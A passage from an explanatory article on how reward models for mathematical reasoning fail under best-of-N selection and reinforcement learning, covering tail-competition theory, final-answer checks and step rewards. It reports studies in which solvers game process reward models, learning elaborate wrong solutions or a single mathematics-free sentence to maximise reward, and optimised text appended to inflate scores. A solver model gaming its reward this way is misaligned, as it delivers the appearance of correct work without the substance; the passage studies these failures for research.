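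This result may partly reflect format rather than reasoning. The prompt asked for a number after four hash marks, and the laundry solution did not end that way. Many MATH-500 answers aren't plain numbers, which might also explain the very low accuracy on that benchmark. A penalty on unusual solutions would favour solutions that follow the requested format.

In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on preference pairs, and a Skywork process reward model. Accuracy stopped improving at about 30 samples but did not clearly fall, while the share of problems with at least one right solution kept growing. As the number of samples increased, a new wrong solution more often displaced a right one.

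For most problems, the highest-scoring wrong solution had an answer that appeared fewer than five times in the whole sample. Li and colleagues suggest that reward models score rare mistakes inaccurately because their training pairs contain few of them. But if most wrong solutions have rare answers, the highest-scoring one will usually have a rare answer even if rarity has no effect on the score.

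Adding up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer makes a rare wrong answer less likely to be selected. With 32 solutions per MATH problem from Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the preference-trained model's accuracy from 47% to 53%, still below the 57% from majority voting. The process reward model's accuracy was 62% with or without adding up scores.

### Averages and extremes

To explain why accuracy falls in some cases and levels off in others, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, compare the highest-scoring right solution with the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one sample to two improves accuracy exactly when pairwise accuracy, the probability that a random right solution outscores a random wrong one, is above one half. For large N, accuracy depends only on the highest scores in each group.

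If scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of N scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln N). A group with a lower average but a wider spread therefore catches up eventually. Yano and colleagues estimate the crossover by setting the two maxima equal:

N* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)]

Suppose right solutions score 1.5 points higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong solutions is 1.5, the crossover comes at about 90 samples. If it is 1.25, the crossover comes at about 66 million, far more than anyone would draw in practice. A modest difference in spread can therefore determine whether a reward model visibly fails in ordinary use. The formula is approximate and ignores how many solutions are right.

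Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 10,000 solutions per problem, drawn from mathematics and programming collections. They scored these with six reward models, including four from the preference-trained Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Correct solutions scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong ones often varied more, a combination that eventually makes accuracy fall. Depending on the solver and the reward model, accuracy rose slowly, levelled off or fell.

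They also propose a rule for stopping sampling early. The rule fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher mean represents right solutions. If the other curve is wider, the rule estimates N* and stops sampling there, but never before 32 samples. It improved accuracy and saved computation where accuracy would otherwise have fallen. It needs no answer key, but it would fail on a problem where wrong solutions score higher on average.

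### Training a solver on the score

Best-of-N can only select mistakes that the solver already makes. Reinforcement learning changes the solver, so a rare mistake that scores well can become routine.

Tiwari and colleagues tested how far optimisation could raise the scores of process reward models. In one experiment, a program searched for short pieces of text that would raise a flawed solution's score when added to it. With Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, text optimised on eight solutions raised the average score of eight others from 0.31 to 0.92, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rose only from 0.32 to 0.38 with the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, and it fell from 0.29 to 0.25 with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The researchers think the text didn't raise the Qwen model's scores because a solution's score under that model is the score of its lowest-scoring step, so raising the score of one step doesn't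 help if another stays low.

A second experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen solver on the 2024 AIME problems with the process reward model's score as the only reward. It used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several solutions to a problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

| Reward model | Reward during training | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
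| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | never above 3–4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | reached 1.0 within 100 steps | fell to 0% |

When trained with the Skywork reward model, the solver learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. On problems from the following year, training raised the average reward from 0.25 to 0.64, but rephrasing the solutions lowered it to 0.47. Tiwari and colleagues therefore attribute 43% of the gain to style. Rephrasing barely changes the scores of ordinary solutions, which supports their interpretation. The other 57% of the gain remained after rephrasing, but little of it can come from correct mathematics, since accuracy hardly improved.

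When the Qwen model provided the reward, the solver learned to write a single introductory sentence with no mathematics in it. Such a response has no wrong step for the reward model to miss, so even a perfect detector of first errors could reward it unless something else required the solver to give an answer. The lowest-step rule seemed to protect the Qwen model in the first experiment, but it rewarded this strategy in the second.

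The set-up was unusually harsh because the solver's accuracy was only 3–4%, or about one right answer on 30 AIME problems. The reward model had almost no right solutions to reinforce, so nearly any increase in reward had to come from wrong ones. A stronger solver might have improved under the same rewards. The experiment also used process reward models, so it doesn't measure how quickly training would exploit a reward model trained on pairs of whole solutions.

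### Adding a final-answer check

For Qwen2.5-Math, Yang and colleagues combined their preference-trained reward model with a program that checks the final answer:

reward = σ(0.5 × r_m) + (r_v − 1)

Here r_m is the reward model's score, and r_v is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The sigmoid σ is between 0 and 1, so the reward is positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. A solution with a wrong answer and a very high score of 6 gets −0.05, while one with a right answer and a very low score of −6 gets +0.05. Even if the reward model overlooks an error, a solution with a wrong answer gets a lower reward than any solution with a right answer.

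The reward model still ranks solutions within each of these two groups. This could help if the model gave lower scores to right answers with flawed reasoning, but it had no training pairs from which to learn this.

The formula also offers less protection if every sampled solution is wrong. GRPO compares solutions with the group's average, so it would reinforce whichever wrong solution the reward model scored highest. Yang and colleagues trained only on problems for which two to five of eight earlier attempts were right. They chose these problems because the solver could learn from them, but this also makes it rare for every sampled solution to be wrong. If a quarter of attempts succeed, the chance that all 32 sampled solutions are wrong is about one in 10,000.

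The Chinese company DeepSeek went further and used no learned reward models, either outcome or process, to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero on reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward with two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for following the required format. The company avoided learned reward models because it had observed reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have taken more computing power and complicated the process. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

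For the later DeepSeek-R1, the company did use a reward model trained on 66,000 preference pairs, but only for general requests such as writing. It used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

### What a final-answer check still rewards

A final-answer check doesn't test the reasoning. In the rectangle problem, solutions A to D give the right area and E and F don't. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so A, B, C and D each get +0.71, while E and F get −1.41. Every token of D gets the same +0.71 as every token of A, even though D contains two mistakes.

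The check does discourage some errors indirectly. The false width of 8 appears in D, which training reinforces, and in E, which it discourages twice as strongly. Training therefore makes a mistake less common if it usually leads to a wrong answer. It doesn't correct mistakes that leave the answer unchanged. In the counting problem, a solver that always starts from 1,000 integers instead of 999 still reaches 400 and gets the full reward. Right answers with flawed reasoning are common on hard problems, so many such errors go uncorrected.

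One possible remedy is to reward steps as well as answers. For its comparison, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, July 2026) trained a very small solver, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K. The process reward was the share of a solution's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for excessive length. The study used no learned reward model.

| Reward | Accuracy, 1,319 problems | Solutions with valid reasoning, 45 problems |
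|---|---|---|
| None (untrained solver) | 33.1% | 56% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% |

The step reward raised accuracy by 10 points more than the final-answer reward did. Palandye and colleagues also say in their abstract that it produced more valid steps, but their measurements contradict this. Training on steps alone gave the lowest share of valid reasoning, 22%, and its long solutions often contradicted themselves. With only 45 problems, the difference between 22% and 40% could be chance, but the difference between 22% and 60% is probably real.

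An invalid step can still contain a number that matches the reference, and a valid step from a different method may not match anything in it. The step reward also used worked solutions, which the final-answer reward didn't need. The experiment shows that this extra information can help a tiny solver reach correct answers on grade-school problems, but not that rewarding steps produces sound reasoning.

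### Reward errors that do little harm

Ranking accuracy counts every misranked pair as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that this is a mistake, because some errors in a reward hardly affect training and others speed it up. Their analysis uses a simplified solver that chooses among a fixed list of responses to one prompt. In the simplest case, training changes each response's logit (the number that determines its probability) at the rate

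probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward)

A common response with a fairly good reward can therefore gain ground faster than a rare response with an excellent one. This leads to five categories:

| Category | Error in the reward | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Benign I | A response gets the wrong reward, but one below the solver's initial average | Little, unless the response is actually the best one |
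| Benign II | A response that the solver almost never writes gets the wrong reward | Little |
| Beneficial I | A mediocre response, more common than the best one, gets too low a reward | Can speed up learning by steering the solver away from it |
| Harmful I | A bad response gets a higher reward than the best one | Can cause reward hacking |
| Harmful II | A bad response, more common than the best one, gets a reward between the average and the best | Can stall learning |

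A subtle error that the reward model misses usually belongs in one of the harmful categories. The model gives the flawed solution nearly the score it would deserve without the error. That score is normally well above average, so Benign I doesn't apply. Neither does Beneficial I, which covers rewards that are too low. If the flawed solution scores higher than the best correct solution, the error is Harmful I. If it scores slightly lower but the solver writes it more often, the error is Harmful II.

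Suppose the solver answers the cosine problem with the flawed solution 30% of the time and a correct one 5% of the time. The reward model gives them 0.8 and 0.9, and the average reward is 0.5. Each solution's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times its reward above the average, which is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for the flawed solution and 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 for the correct one. Training therefore initially raises the flawed solution's logit faster, although the reward model ranks the pair correctly. If the two scores were equal, the flawed solution's lead would grow even faster, and the reward would never favour the correct one.

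The exception is an error the solver rarely makes (Benign II). But this protection weakens with longer training, because the mathematical guarantee then requires the flawed response to be even rarer. The guarantee also doesn't cover best-of-N. In the opening example, deceptive solutions made up only 0.8% of the solver's output but determined almost every choice among 400 samples.

Real solvers also learn from many problems at once, which the simplified analysis leaves out, so a mistake that is rare on one problem may share a pattern with mistakes on thousands of others.

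To test the theory, Shang and colleagues changed ranking accuracy so that it ignores misranked pairs in which the worse response scores below the solver's average. They trained four small language models on general prompts with 13 reward models, using a separate reward model as the measure of true quality. The new metric was usually better than ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting which reward models would train better solvers, but its correlation with the solvers' improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

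They also tested partial credit, on prompts with two formatting or wording requirements. When one requirement was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could leave the solver satisfying only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it to satisfy both. In some other cases, only partial credit worked. A reward for each correct step in a mathematical solution is also partial credit, so whether it helps may depend on how often the solver already writes complete, correct solutions.
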